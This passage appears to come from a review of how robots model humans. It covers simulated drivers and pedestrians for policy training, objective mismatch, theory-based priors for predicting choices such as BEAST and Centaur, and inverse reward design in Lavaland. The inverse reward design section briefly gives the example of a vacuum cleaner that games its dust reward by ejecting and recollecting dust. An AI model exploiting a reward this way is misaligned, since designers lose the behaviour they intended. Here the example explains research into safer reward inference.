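| Attention network | Yes | 1.57 | 0.02 |
| Ellipse | No | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Straight line | No | 2.37 | 0.67 |
| DMP | No | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The simple network is left out because no metric favoured it. The best training model moved its hand more slowly than people do, at 0.29 m/s compared with 0.37 m/s, and much less smoothly. Its ability to react may have helped, but that can't fully explain its usefulness, because the ellipse giver does not react and was nearly as useful.

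However, regret doesn't show how far apart the best and worst models are, because the worst model scores 1 whether its policy fails constantly or performs slightly worse than the best. Jiang and colleagues say that the models differed in usefulness, but they trained only three policies per model, each from a different random seed. They also give the number of handover tests per pairing as 200 in one place and 20 in another.

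Their baseline for random choice is also wrong, because it averages regret over the metrics instead of over the models. If nine of ten metrics selected the worst model and the tenth selected one with a regret of 0.8, the baseline would be 0.98 and the tenth metric would seem better than chance. Picking one of the six givers at random would give an average regret between 0.29 and 0.46, depending on which one is missing. The Fréchet distance did worse than chance however chance is calculated, so the mistake matters mainly for metrics with middling scores.

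### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, described a similar problem in robots that learn to predict the effects of their own actions. Such a robot solves two separate problems:

Fitting: choose θ to maximise Σ log p_θ(next state | state, action)

Acting: choose actions to maximise the total reward expected under p_θ

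The first line does not include reward, so the fit gives an error that would ruin the task no more weight than an equally improbable error that would make no difference. Lambert and colleagues called this *objective mismatch*.

Researchers trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. On recordings of expert performance, models that predicted better also tended to earn more reward. On data covering the full range of situations, there was no clear relationship. The researchers then adjusted the last layer of one cart model, about 1% of its parameters, to make the controller worse without making the predictions worse. The reward fell from 176 to 98 while the prediction score rose slightly. A good prediction score therefore does not guarantee good control, but because the change was deliberate, the experiment gives little evidence of how often the problem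 occurs by accident.

As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to errors near the best trajectory. The cart then learned from less data, but the method requires knowing that trajectory in advance. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys later remedies, which tie the model more closely to the decisions it is used to make.

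In Lambert's setting, as in the merging task, a robot uses its model to make predictions, and in the merging task wrong predictions sometimes led to better plans. Jiang and colleagues instead use the human model to give the robot practice. Even a perfect copy of a person might be a poor choice for this, because most encounters with a competent driver are uneventful and the robot may learn little from them.

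### Why practice with bad drivers might help

The clearest evidence comes from tests in IDM traffic, where the policy trained with IDM drivers earned an average reward of 26.9. Policies trained with Gipps, Krauß or any of the three networks earned more in the same traffic, although the networks' cars had crash rates of 45% to 63%.

No policy can do better in IDM traffic than the best possible policy for that traffic, so the IDM-trained policy must have fallen short of the best. Either it had not finished learning, or the training and test versions of IDM differed because they came from different recordings. Each driving policy trained for 40,000 steps. With many more steps, the advantage of training with other drivers might shrink or vanish, but the study did not vary the amount of training. Its result applies to robots that learn from limited practice, as most do.

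Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult drivers help if their behaviour has enough structure to learn from. Suppose a smooth driver cuts in on the robot once in 1,000 steps and a clumsy one once in 50. Over 40,000 steps, the robot sees 40 cut-ins from the first and 800 from the second, so it can estimate the results of braking about 4.5 times as precisely. If clumsy drivers also drift sideways before cutting in, the robot can learn to brake when it sees the drift. A random driver also cuts in often, but without warning, so the robot can learn little beyond keeping its distance from everyone.

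This would explain the finding that policies trained with random drivers were poor. The regret scores fit this explanation less well. The milder random driver had a regret of 0.45, while two other models had regrets of 0.85 or higher, and at least one of those must have been a rule-based driver that almost never crashed. Drivers that are difficult in structured ways may be best for training, but random drivers were apparently not always worse than smooth ones.

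The choice of test drivers probably contributed to this. Of the eight test models, three were copying networks and two were random, and the average reward weights all eight equally. A policy accustomed to erratic traffic has an advantage in such tests that it might not have on a motorway. In the reported results, policies trained with rule-based drivers did particularly badly among cars driven by the networks, while policies trained with the networks coped fairly well with rule-based drivers. This objection doesn't apply to the IDM result, because it comes from a single, orderly kind of traffic.

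*Beyond Simulation* (2025) examines whether traffic models tuned for the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a standard realism benchmark, are suitable for training a driving policy, and proposes two additional metrics for assessing this. It also adjusts the models to handle scenes where they control only some of the vehicles, as happens when the policy being trained drives one of the cars.

### Robots in simulated crowds

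Research on robots that move through crowds gives some independent support for the idea that harder training helps. In *A Comparative Study of Human Motion Models in Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2025) trained 27 navigation policies, one for each combination of three learning methods, three pedestrian models and three sets of scenes. They tested each policy with all three pedestrian models, in crowds of 5 to 25.

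The first pedestrian model, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), picks the collision-free velocity closest to the pedestrian's preferred velocity. It relies on others to cooperate. The social force model treats a pedestrian as a particle that is pulled towards a goal and pushed away from other people by a force that falls off exponentially with distance. The headed version adds the direction a person is facing, which limits sideways and backward steps.

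Simple untrained robots, such as one that drives straight ahead, succeeded most often among ORCA pedestrians and least often among social-force ones. After training, the ranking of the pedestrian models changed. With the best learning method, policies trained among ORCA pedestrians accelerated more sharply and entered people's personal space more often. Those trained with the social force model moved most gently and kept more distance, and those trained with its headed version took the shortest and fastest routes. The pedestrian model used in training affected these results much more than the one used in testing.

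Policies trained with either force model kept more distance from ORCA pedestrians than from pedestrians simulated with the model they were trained on. Van Der Meer and colleagues take this as a sign that the policies generalise well, but any policy should do better in ORCA crowds if those crowds are easier. The averages over all three test models are better evidence, since every policy faced the same mixture of crowds.

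The pedestrians also could not see the robot during training, so they never made way for it. The researchers chose this to make training harder. In tests, where pedestrians could see the robot, the robot using the best method still reached its goal nearly every time, so the unrealistic assumption did little visible harm. The study cannot show whether training with a more realistic crowd would have produced a better robot, because the researchers did not fit their models to real crowds or measure how realistic they were.

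### Why tests still need realistic people

Neither study tested its robots with real people. *DRL-VO* (2023) reports trials of a navigation robot among pedestrians. Most people adjusted their path slightly and walked on, but some stopped to watch the robot or followed it, and a few hurried away in fear. A robot could do well with all three simulated crowds without ever encountering a person who follows it.

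Driving research suggests that the choice of simulated people also changes which robot looks best. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) reports that Hagedorn and colleagues tested many planners with a learned, reactive traffic model in place of IDM. The planners' scores fell by different amounts, enough to change their ranking, and Hagedorn and colleagues concluded that IDM traffic overstates planners' performance. Learning-based planners compared more favourably with the rest in the learned traffic of *nuPlan-R* (2025).

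Some of this change may have little to do with driving quality. The 2026 paper points out that the tests partly score a planner on how closely it follows the recorded human driver. The planner may have good reason to depart from that recording once the surrounding cars react, but it still loses points.

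## Theory as a starting point that data can correct

The first section described a soft prior for a single number, a pedestrian's chance of taking a detour. A neural network that predicts what people do has thousands of weights, and nobody can write down a sensible guess for each of them. But training has to start from some set of weights, and a small data set doesn't move the network far from them. An engineer can therefore put a theory of human behaviour into the starting weights and let the data correct it.

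The case of a single weight shows how this works. Let w₀ be its starting value and ŵ the value that fits the data best. If training reduces the squared error in steps of size η, then after t steps

w_t = ŵ + (1 − ηh)ᵗ(w₀ − ŵ)

where h measures how strongly the data constrain the weight. With ηh = 0.01, 37% of the original gap remains after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. If the data have no bearing on the weight, h is zero and the weight stays at w₀ however long training lasts. The weights of a real network affect one another, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a starting assumption will fade where there is data and persist where there is none.

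### A network that learns a theory first

Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, applied this idea to the choices between gambles from the first section. Their theory was BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a psychological model that predicts a choice of gamble A over gamble B when

(BEV_A − BEV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0

BEV is the person's best estimate of a gamble's average pay-off, and e is random error. ST is a set of mental simulations that imitate four tendencies: expecting the worst outcome, treating all outcomes as equally likely, caring mainly about whether one wins or loses, and avoiding immediate regret.

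The researchers generated about 100,000 pairs of gambles in the format of the 2015 prediction competition and used BEAST to predict how often people would choose each gamble. They trained a network to reproduce these predictions, then trained it further on the competition's human choices. For this second stage they used a learning rate a thousand times smaller, so that the new data would not quickly overwrite what the network had learned from BEAST. They repeated the procedure for the 2018 competition with 85,000 artificial problems. The finished network's only inputs are the pay-offs and probabilities that a participant sees.

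| Method | Squared error × 100, 2015 | Squared error × 100, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained only on human choices | 7.39 | – |
| BEAST alone | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Competition winner | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Best earlier mixture of BEAST and machine learning | 0.70 | – |
| Network trained on BEAST, then on human choices | 0.53 | 0.48 |

For the 2015 problems, the network without a theory typically missed the share of people choosing a gamble by about 27 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the network that started from BEAST. Starting from BEAST gave an error 24% below the best earlier result for 2015 and 16% below that of the 2018 winner. Bourgin and colleagues' figures show a 31% improvement over BEAST itself, although they describe the 16% as that improvement.

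The competitions' test sets were small enough that luck could affect the results, so the researchers collected 242,879 choices on 13,006 problems, with an average of 16 people per problem. They set aside a fifth of the problems for testing and trained networks on different shares of the rest, starting either from random weights or from the weights that reproduced BEAST.

| Share of training data | Approximate number of problems | Reduction in squared error × 100 from starting with BEAST |
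|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2.3 (from 3.9 to 1.6) |
| 25% | 2,600 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 5,200 | 0.03 |
| 75% | 7,800 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.002 |

From the first row to the second, the data grew 25-fold and the benefit of the theory shrank by about the same factor. With all the data, the benefit was negligible, although the network that started from BEAST still needed fewer training passes. With 4% of the data, that network predicted better than the best of the other types of algorithm, a random forest, did with all the data.

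This is strong evidence from real people that a theory can replace a large amount of data, but the conditions were favourable. The problems people answered came from the same artificial set used to train the network, so its training had included BEAST's answers to the test problems. That is fair, since anyone can calculate BEAST's answer to a new problem, but it means that the theory and the data covered exactly the same kind of choice. BEAST also came out of decades of experiments on gambling, and roboticists have nothing comparable for how drivers merge.

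Bourgin and colleagues leave open whether a cruder theory would do as well. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) suggests that the quality of the theory matters. That study gave a machine-learning program a theory's prediction as an extra input, and compared BEAST with other theories such as prospect theory. It recommends starting from a good descriptive model when data is limited, because better predictions from the theory are likely to produce better final predictions. For programs built from decision trees, though, the theory need not be accurate as long as it separates problems that people treat differently. If a theory predicts 60% wherever the true figure is 80%, and 30% wherever the true figure is 50%, the program can learn to correct both numbers.

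*Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) later applied the same approach to gambles described in words. It trained language models on 20,000 artificial choices labelled by BEAST, then fine-tuned them on a much smaller set of human choices.

### What ten thousand gambles revealed

A large data set also shows which parts of a theory cause its errors. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) uses 9,831 problems to compare theories, ordered from most to least constrained. Expected utility theory values a gamble at Σ u(x)p, where x is a pay-off, p is its probability and u is the person's subjective value for it. Prospect theory replaces p with a subjective weight π(p). The researchers had small neural networks learn u and π instead of choosing formulas for them, so each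 theory performed as well as its form allowed.

| Constraint on the model | Majority preference predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with u learned | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, with u and π learned | 82.3% |
| None: any function of the two gambles | 84.8% |
| Mixture of two versions of u and two of π | 84.2% |

The unconstrained network had the advantage mainly because it could let the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer. Theories that value each gamble separately cannot represent this effect, however much data they receive. The mixture model can, because the weight it gives each version of u and π depends on both gambles. BEAST also lets the gambles affect each other. It was the best model on small data sets but fell behind as the data grew.

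The ranking of theories can also depend on sample size. A popular later version of prospect theory outperformed the simpler version on data sets the size of earlier experiments, but did worse on the full set. Psychologists had reason to prefer the later version given their data, and an engineer who tests human models on a few dozen people could easily make a similar choice.

Data can correct a theory without replacing it. Ho and Griffiths describe a method by Agrawal and colleagues that uses a neural network to find where a simpler, interpretable model goes wrong. Researchers then add the missing factors to the simpler model until it predicts about as well as the network. Agrawal and colleagues applied the method to more than ten million judgements about which pedestrians an autonomous car should hit in an unavoidable collision.

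### Centaur and its critics

The gamble network can predict only choices between gambles. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a single model that is meant to cover any experiment researchers can describe in words. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices. They left Llama's weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Llama was trained on text, so any assumptions about people that Centaur starts with come from how people write, not from an explicit theory.

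Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants it had not seen, and it predicted their choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments they compared. Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 0.64 (an average negative log-likelihood of 0.44), compared with 0.57 for the specialised models and 0.56 for Llama without fine-tuning. Centaur also predicted well when the researchers changed the story around a task or added a third option to a two-option game. In the three-option game, its negative log-likelihood was 0.42, while the specialised model's was 0.98, barely better than the 1.10 expected from random guessing.

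These scores measure how well a model predicts a participant's next choice when it can see the previous ones. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, argue that predicting well in this way doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour when the model acts by itself. Suppose a person chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The left machine pays more for the first 50 trials and the right one pays more after that. The person switches from left to right once, at trial 55. A model that repeats the last choice with probability 98/99 predicts this person almost perfectly, since it is badly wrong on only one trial. When it plays by itself, it also switches about once in 100 trials, but at a random moment, regardless of the rewards.

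Namazova and colleagues found a similar pattern in Centaur. In a task with one such reversal, it predicted choices better than the original Llama but adapted less when it played by itself, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end. This result is weaker because the choices in the comparison came from a simple learning model rather than people. In another task, people explore more when they have more choices left to benefit from what they learn. Centaur predicted their choices well but did not show this effect in its own play. In a card-sorting test absent from its training data, a specialised model was better than Centaur at both predicting people and behaving like them.

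The two groups disagree about the exploration task. Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play it alone, and reported that it scored and explored about as much as people do. They compared total scores and a fitted measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how often Centaur picked the better machine as the game went on, so both results may be correct. Namazova and colleagues also point out that the usual scoring puts the older models at a disadvantage, because psychologists normally fit those models to each participant separately.

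The kind of accuracy a robot needs depends on how it uses the human model. A car that observes the driver's real actions and replans several times a second mostly needs good predictions a short time ahead. A simulated partner used in training has to generate actions for a whole game, so its mistakes can build up.

Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour but proposes no mechanisms of thought, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs does not show that it works as people do. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur isn't even general, because it performs the same task in all 160 experiments, continuing a story about somebody taking part in an experiment. An engineer can accept all of this and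 still use the predictions, because a simulator needs no realistic mechanism, as Namazova and colleagues acknowledge. However, without a known mechanism it is hard to tell in advance where the predictions will fail.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) gives some conditions under which Centaur's simulated choices were good enough to help find theories that also hold for people. The task closely resembled one in Centaur's training data, participants received no feedback, and the trials were independent. When a person works beside a robot, the person does get feedback, and each choice depends on earlier ones.

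### Starting from a competent cook

For most robot tasks, nobody has a theory as detailed as BEAST. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, used the much simpler assumption that people are closer to acting optimally than to acting at random. They tested it in Overcooked, the cooking game described earlier.

At each step, a player can move in four directions, wait, or interact with an object. A network with random weights tends to spread its probability widely over these six actions in every situation. Training changes these predictions in situations the data covers, but elsewhere the network stays close to its initial predictions. As Yang and colleagues point out, random weights therefore amount to a prior that people behave randomly.

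To replace this prior, they first trained an agent by self-play in about 1.5 million generated kitchens. They copied its weights into the human model, which had the same structure, and then trained that model by behaviour cloning on a small set of games. The model only had to learn from these games how people fall short of good play, because self-play had already covered how to use pots and onions. The robot then trained with the human model as its partner, again in many kitchens.

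In one version, the researchers froze every layer except the last, so that the human games could change only how the network turns its internal description of the kitchen into actions. The data therefore can't correct the part of the prior held in the frozen layers. This assumes that the description learned in self-play contains everything needed to predict a person. For example, self-play agents never get tired, so their training doesn't require them to represent how long a partner has been playing. If people slow down after ten minutes, the last layer may not have the information it needs to learn this.

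The data came from one game in each of 40 kitchens, 32,000 time steps in total, and all the people were simulated. The simulated cook picked the next task greedily and planned a route to it, but waited with probability one half at every step. Yang and colleagues argue that such a cook gives their method no unfair advantage because it scores far below the optimum. But apart from the waiting, it plans fairly competently, as the prior assumes people do. Real cooks also take bad routes and forget soups. The researchers report similar results from preliminary tests with two other simulated cooks, which sometimes chose worse moves and goals.

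In five kitchens not in the training data, the clone that started from random weights never delivered a soup. The clones that started from self-play scored much closer to the simulated cook, even though the methods were almost equal on the usual measure of prediction error.

| Starting weights | Prediction error in unseen kitchens | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.60 | No |
| Self-play | 1.70 | Yes |
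| Self-play, all but the last layer frozen | 1.61 | Yes |

Yang and colleagues attribute this to waiting. The random-start clone lowered its error mostly by giving waiting a high probability, without learning what to do the rest of the time. Models with similar errors can behave very differently. Suppose a person waits half the time and otherwise makes the one best move. A model that gives waiting a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest equally among the other five actions has an average error of about 1.5. Another model gives waiting 0.5 and one move 0.49, and that move is correct 70% of the times the person moves. Its error is also about 1.5, because the measure heavily penalises confident mistakes in the other 30%. The second model will usually cook a soup, while the first will wander around the kitchen.

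The robots' results fit the last section's finding that prediction scores don't reliably show how useful a human model is. Robots trained with either of the self-play-based human models earned the most with the simulated cook in almost all the unseen kitchens, though sometimes by small margins. A robot trained with the random-start clone did worse than the self-play agent. So a poor human model can be less useful than assuming people play optimally, at least in a game where people and optimal agents follow similar strategies at different speeds.

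These margins are weak evidence about real people, because none took part. The comparison between clones is more convincing, because a clone that cannot make soup in a new kitchen is a poor model of anyone who can.

### A prior over habits

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to how people, on average, differ from optimal agents. A robot that works with one person would also benefit from learning that person's habits, but the noisily rational model cannot learn them if the person's rewards are already known. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who has three routes to work and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is better. Given the reward for each route, the model treats each day's choice as a separate random error, so it still predicts route B on the fifth day.

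Their alternative is to assume that people choose a whole policy, and that the errors within a policy are consistent. The probability of a policy π is

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, as before, but each observed action now changes the probabilities of all the policies by Bayes' rule.

In a simpler example, a commuter has two routes and takes the worse one, A, on a fixed share q of days, where q can be 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Because A is worse, a policy that uses it more often has a lower prior probability, proportional to exp(−2.5q).

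| Days on route A so far, without exception | Noisily rational prediction of A | Prediction of A from the distribution over policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.82 |

Both models start with the same prediction, but only the second learns the habit, and it can do so without having to explain the habit by what the commuter wants. If the robot in the puddle example had already known how much the pedestrian minded robots, it could have treated the wide path as a habit at that spot and had less reason to expect a detour elsewhere.

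A real task has far too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore trained a network that takes the current situation and a list of 1,000 random numbers, z, and gives action probabilities. Each z defines a different simulated person. GAMMA, the partner generator in the Overcooked section, uses a similar list but learns it from recorded games, whereas this network learns without any human data by maximising

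E[β J(π)] + entropy of the distribution over policies

The first term favours people who cook well, and the second keeps them from all cooking in the same way. Nobody can calculate the entropy directly, so a second network estimates it by learning to tell the generated policies from random ones. The random policies mostly stick to one or two actions in each situation, which builds in the assumption that people are consistent. The researchers then had 50,000 of the generated people play one game each, and trained another network to predict a player's next action from everything that player had done so far.

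They tested these predictions on the games that Carroll and colleagues had recorded with real people in three kitchens. The policy distribution predicted people nearly as well as a behaviour clone trained on other human games from the same kitchen, although its only human data came from the game in progress, which lasted about three minutes. The noisily rational model was no more accurate than random guessing.

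This last comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of the recorded actions were waiting, which a noisily rational cook seldom does. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out the waiting, the noisily rational model improved but still predicted less well than the other two. The policy distribution's advantage therefore came only partly from predicting how often people stand still. The policy distribution's most probable action was correct slightly less often than the clone's.

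Two further tests help show what the reward contributed. One model used the same procedure with random policies as its prior, so it could adapt to a player but had no information about what cooks try to do. It seemed to do well, but it predicted badly once the researchers left out the waiting. A clone that started from random weights and learned only during the current game also generally did worse than the policy distribution. So even a model that can adapt needs some knowledge of the person's goal to predict well within three minutes.

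The evidence on cooperation is weaker because the robot's partner was a behaviour clone rather than a person. Robots trained with the policy distribution did consistently better than those trained with the noisily rational model, and came close to those trained with a behaviour clone. However, robots that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as those that could not. The distribution may therefore have helped mainly by giving robots varied partners to train with, as in fictitious co-play, rather than by helping them adapt to a particular partner. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that memory didn't help because robots with memory are harder to train.

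### Learning a correction to the reward-based model

Another approach keeps the reward-based formula and lets data adjust part of it. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant β with a learned function of the situation:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β(s) Q(s, a))

A driver might choose reliably on an open road and erratically at a busy junction, so a single β would be too low for the road and too high for the junction. Letting β vary with the state, as β(s), makes the model more flexible and adds little computation. But unless β(s) is negative, the model still can't predict that a commuter usually takes the worse route.

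A learned bonus c(s, a), added to βQ(s, a) inside the exponential, would remove this limit. If route B is worth 1 more than route A and β = 1, a bonus of 3.2 for route A raises its probability from 0.27 to 0.9. Penalising large bonuses would return the model to the plain reward-based prediction wherever there was no data. The penalty is necessary because a bonus that can take any value in any situation can reproduce any behaviour. Laidlaw and Dragan likewise argue that a model with a sufficiently flexible reward function is equivalent to imitation and loses the advantage of assuming that people pursue goals.

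### When the starting assumption fades

| | Network trained on BEAST | Clone started from self-play | Distribution over policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial assumption | People choose as a psychological theory predicts | People play optimally | People have consistent, fairly good policies |
| What corrects it | Choices by many people | Games by many people | The current person's actions |
| When correction happens | Before use | Before use | During use |
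| Evidence from real people | Predictions of choices | None | Predictions of recorded games |

A prior in the starting weights matters less as researchers collect data, but only in situations like those in the data. In Yang and colleagues' tests in unseen kitchens, starting from self-play made the difference between cooking and getting stuck. When they trained clones on 16,000 time steps from the test kitchen, the prediction error was 1.10 with random starting weights and 1.12 with self-play weights, so the prior no longer helped by that measure. Engineers who test a human model only in familiar kitchens could conclude that the prior is useless, even though the robot may need it in an unfamiliar home.

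The policy distribution influences the robot's predictions less as each interaction goes on, and regains its full influence when the robot meets someone new. How quickly its influence declines depends on β. If the commuter's policies had prior probabilities proportional to exp(−10q) instead of exp(−2.5q), four days on route A would raise the predicted probability of A only to 0.53, compared with 0.82 in the table. A prior that strongly favours good decisions makes predictions more accurate for people who make them, but the robot takes longer to recognise people who don't.

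This makes the policy distribution poorly suited to brief encounters with people who behave unexpectedly. The panicking driver in Swamy and colleagues' comparison came to a complete stop when another car got close. A robot that learns only from the driver it is currently interacting with would not see this habit until it had to respond to it. A network fine-tuned on recordings of many drivers could learn to expect it if some of those drivers had panicked.

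## Inverse reward design: treating the written reward as evidence

In the earlier cases, the robot treated its own reward function as correct and was uncertain only about other people. But a human designer wrote that function, and designers make mistakes. If a designer rewards a vacuum cleaner for the dust it collects, the vacuum cleaner can score well by ejecting the dust and collecting it again. The function the designer writes is the *proxy reward*, and the one that expresses what the designer wanted is the *true reward*. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat the proxy as evidence about the true reward.

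"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. She writes a reward function that makes the robot hurry to the target and prefer dirt. She never thought of lava, so her function doesn't penalise it, and when the robot later comes to some, it drives in. A robot that knew which terrain Alice had in mind could work out that her function gives no guidance about lava.

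### A noisily rational designer

Inverse reward design assumes that a proxy reward is likely to the extent that it produces good behaviour, according to the true reward, in the environment the designer had in mind. This is the noisily rational model again, except that the person is choosing a reward function. Let θ be the true weights, w the weights the designer wrote down, and M the training environment. Then

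P(w | θ, M) ∝ exp(β θᵀφ_w)

Here φ_w lists the average feature totals, such as the number of grass cells crossed, that the robot would collect in M if it planned with w. The product θᵀφ_w is therefore the true value of the behaviour that w produces. As before, β is the rationality coefficient, here the designer's. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(θ | w, M) ∝ P(θ) exp(β θᵀφ_w) / Z(θ)

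Z(θ) = Σ exp(β θᵀφ_w′), summed over every function w′ the designer could have written

Suppose that on Alice's map the robot can reach the target in six steps on dirt or in four steps, two of them on grass. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and Alice's true extra penalty for a grass cell is either 0 or 3, with equal probability. Her written function sends the robot along the dirt. The true reward is −6 for the dirt path, and for the grass path it is −4 if she doesn't mind grass and −10 if she does. If half the functions she could have written lead to each path and β = 1, she would pick one that leads to the dirt with probability 0.98 if she minds grass and 0.12 if she doesn't. Observing her function therefore raises the probability that she minds grass from 0.5 to 0.89.

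The grass penalty she wrote matters only through the route it produces. Penalties of 2 and 20 both send the robot along the dirt on this map, so they are the same evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the robot's inference to how people interpret language. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. The robot likewise considers what else the designer could have written.

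### Why the normalising constant is hard to compute

Those alternatives enter through Z(θ). Most uses of Bayes' rule can ignore the normalising constant, but Z(θ) depends on θ, which is the unknown. Without it, the robot would learn nothing about grass from Alice's function, because the dirt path is worth −6 whatever she thinks of grass. Z(θ) also accounts for how many of the available functions would have produced equally good behaviour. If nine in ten of them led to the dirt path, Alice might easily have written one without minding grass, and the probability that she minds would rise only to 0.65.

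To calculate Z(θ) exactly, the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every reward function the designer could have written. Ten settings for each of four weights would require solving 10,000 planning problems, and 50 weights would make the calculation infeasible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In one, the robot draws a random sample of reward functions, plans with each of them and sums over the sample. They found that including the candidate θ itself in the sum helped.

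The other approximation replaces the sum over reward functions with a sum over paths:

Z(θ) ≈ (Σ exp(θᵀφ(path)))^β

The likelihood then becomes the probability, raised to the power β, that a noisily rational person with true reward θ would take the path the proxy produces. Inverse reinforcement learning would give the same likelihood to β separate demonstrations of that path. So the robot works out what the proxy would make it do in training, then infers the reward as if the designer had demonstrated that behavior β times. Greater trust in the designer means a higher β, so the path counts as more demonstrations. In the grass example, one demonstration gives 0.89 and three give more than 0.99.

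This version is much easier to compute, but it doesn't account for how many reward functions lead to each path. If nine in ten reward functions led to the dirt, it would still give 0.89 instead of 0.65, and the robot would be too sure of what Alice wanted.

### Planning around lava

The training map contains no lava, so the lava total is zero whatever reward function the designer writes. The lava weight therefore affects neither exp(β θᵀφ_w) nor Z(θ). If weights of −10, 0 and +10 were equally likely before the robot saw the proxy, they remain equally likely afterwards. The robot then faces a choice between a four-step shortcut over one lava cell and an eight-step detour, where each step reduces the reward by 1.

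| Path | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut over lava | −14 | −4 | +6 | −4 | −14 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A planner that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut, just like a robot that reads Alice's function literally. For linear rewards, averaging over the possible weights is the same as planning with the average weights, so the robot's uncertainty doesn't change what it does. A *risk-averse* planner, which here means one that chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward, takes the detour.

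To find the worst case, the robot can either use the single set of weights that is worst for the whole path or let the worst weights differ from step to step, which is more cautious. The step-by-step method worked substantially better in preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is because the robot has only a limited sample of possible weights. Suppose that there are three kinds of unfamiliar terrain, that each is independently worth −10 in a third of the possible rewards, and that the robot draws ten samples. There is a 95% chance that all three terrains are each worth −10 in at least one sample, but only a 31% chance that they are all worth −10 in the same sample.

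Risk-averse planning also depends on the zero point of the features, which normally makes no difference. Suppose the robot measures every path relative to the lava shortcut. The shortcut is then worth 0 under all three lava weights, while the detour is worth +6, −4 or −14. The detour has the lower worst case, so the cautious robot drives over the lava. The researchers compared several reference points and got the best results by measuring features relative to their average in training. Because training contained no lava, avoiding lava is then the safe default. They think this reference point worked well because their training and test maps were similar, and they expect the best one to vary by task.

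### The Lavaland experiments

The main experiments took place in Lavaland, a simulated grid in which the robot moves in four directions. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, apart from the targets. Test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured how often the robot's path entered lava when it took the proxy reward literally and when it inferred the true reward and planned cautiously.

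In the simplest version, as in the example above, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. In another version, it had two sensors that agreed throughout training, but in the test one read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. A literal robot would head for the lava if its reward relied on the second sensor. The inferring robot considered rewards based on either sensor, because both would have produced the same behaviour in training. It planned for the worst case, in which a cell that only one sensor read as a target was worth nothing, so it went to a cell that both sensors read as a target.

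The harder versions had no lava feature. The robot observed each cell as 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give targets +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2, and forgot lava. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear reward directly to 1,000 example readings from the three known terrains. Such examples leave many combinations of the 50 weights undetermined. Lava produces readings that the examples did not contain, so some of the rewards that fit the training behaviour give lava a high value and others give it a very low one. The cautious robot can therefore avoid lava without having a concept of it.

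In the other version, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label. This was much harder for every method. A single mislabelled cell can be enough to lead a literal robot astray. With five lava cells, each with a one-in-five chance of looking like a target, the chance of at least one false target is 67%. The inferring robot had to find a linear reward that reproduced behaviour based on the classifier's labels, and work out which parts of that reward were uncertain.

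Inverse reward design reduced entries into lava, and did so reliably when the features were simple indicators of terrain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the rates only as bars, without figures in the text, so the size of the benefit is hard to state precisely. No person wrote any of the reward functions, and in the two simpler versions the researchers drew the proxy at random. The experiments are good evidence that a robot can use this kind of uncertainty to avoid danger, but they did not test whether real designers choose reward functions as the formula assumes.

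The experiments also show safer behaviour but do not show faster policy learning. The robots planned on known maps, and nobody measured whether the designer model reduced the data needed to learn a policy. The inferring robot needed extra computation because it had to solve planning problems to interpret its reward function.

### What the caution costs

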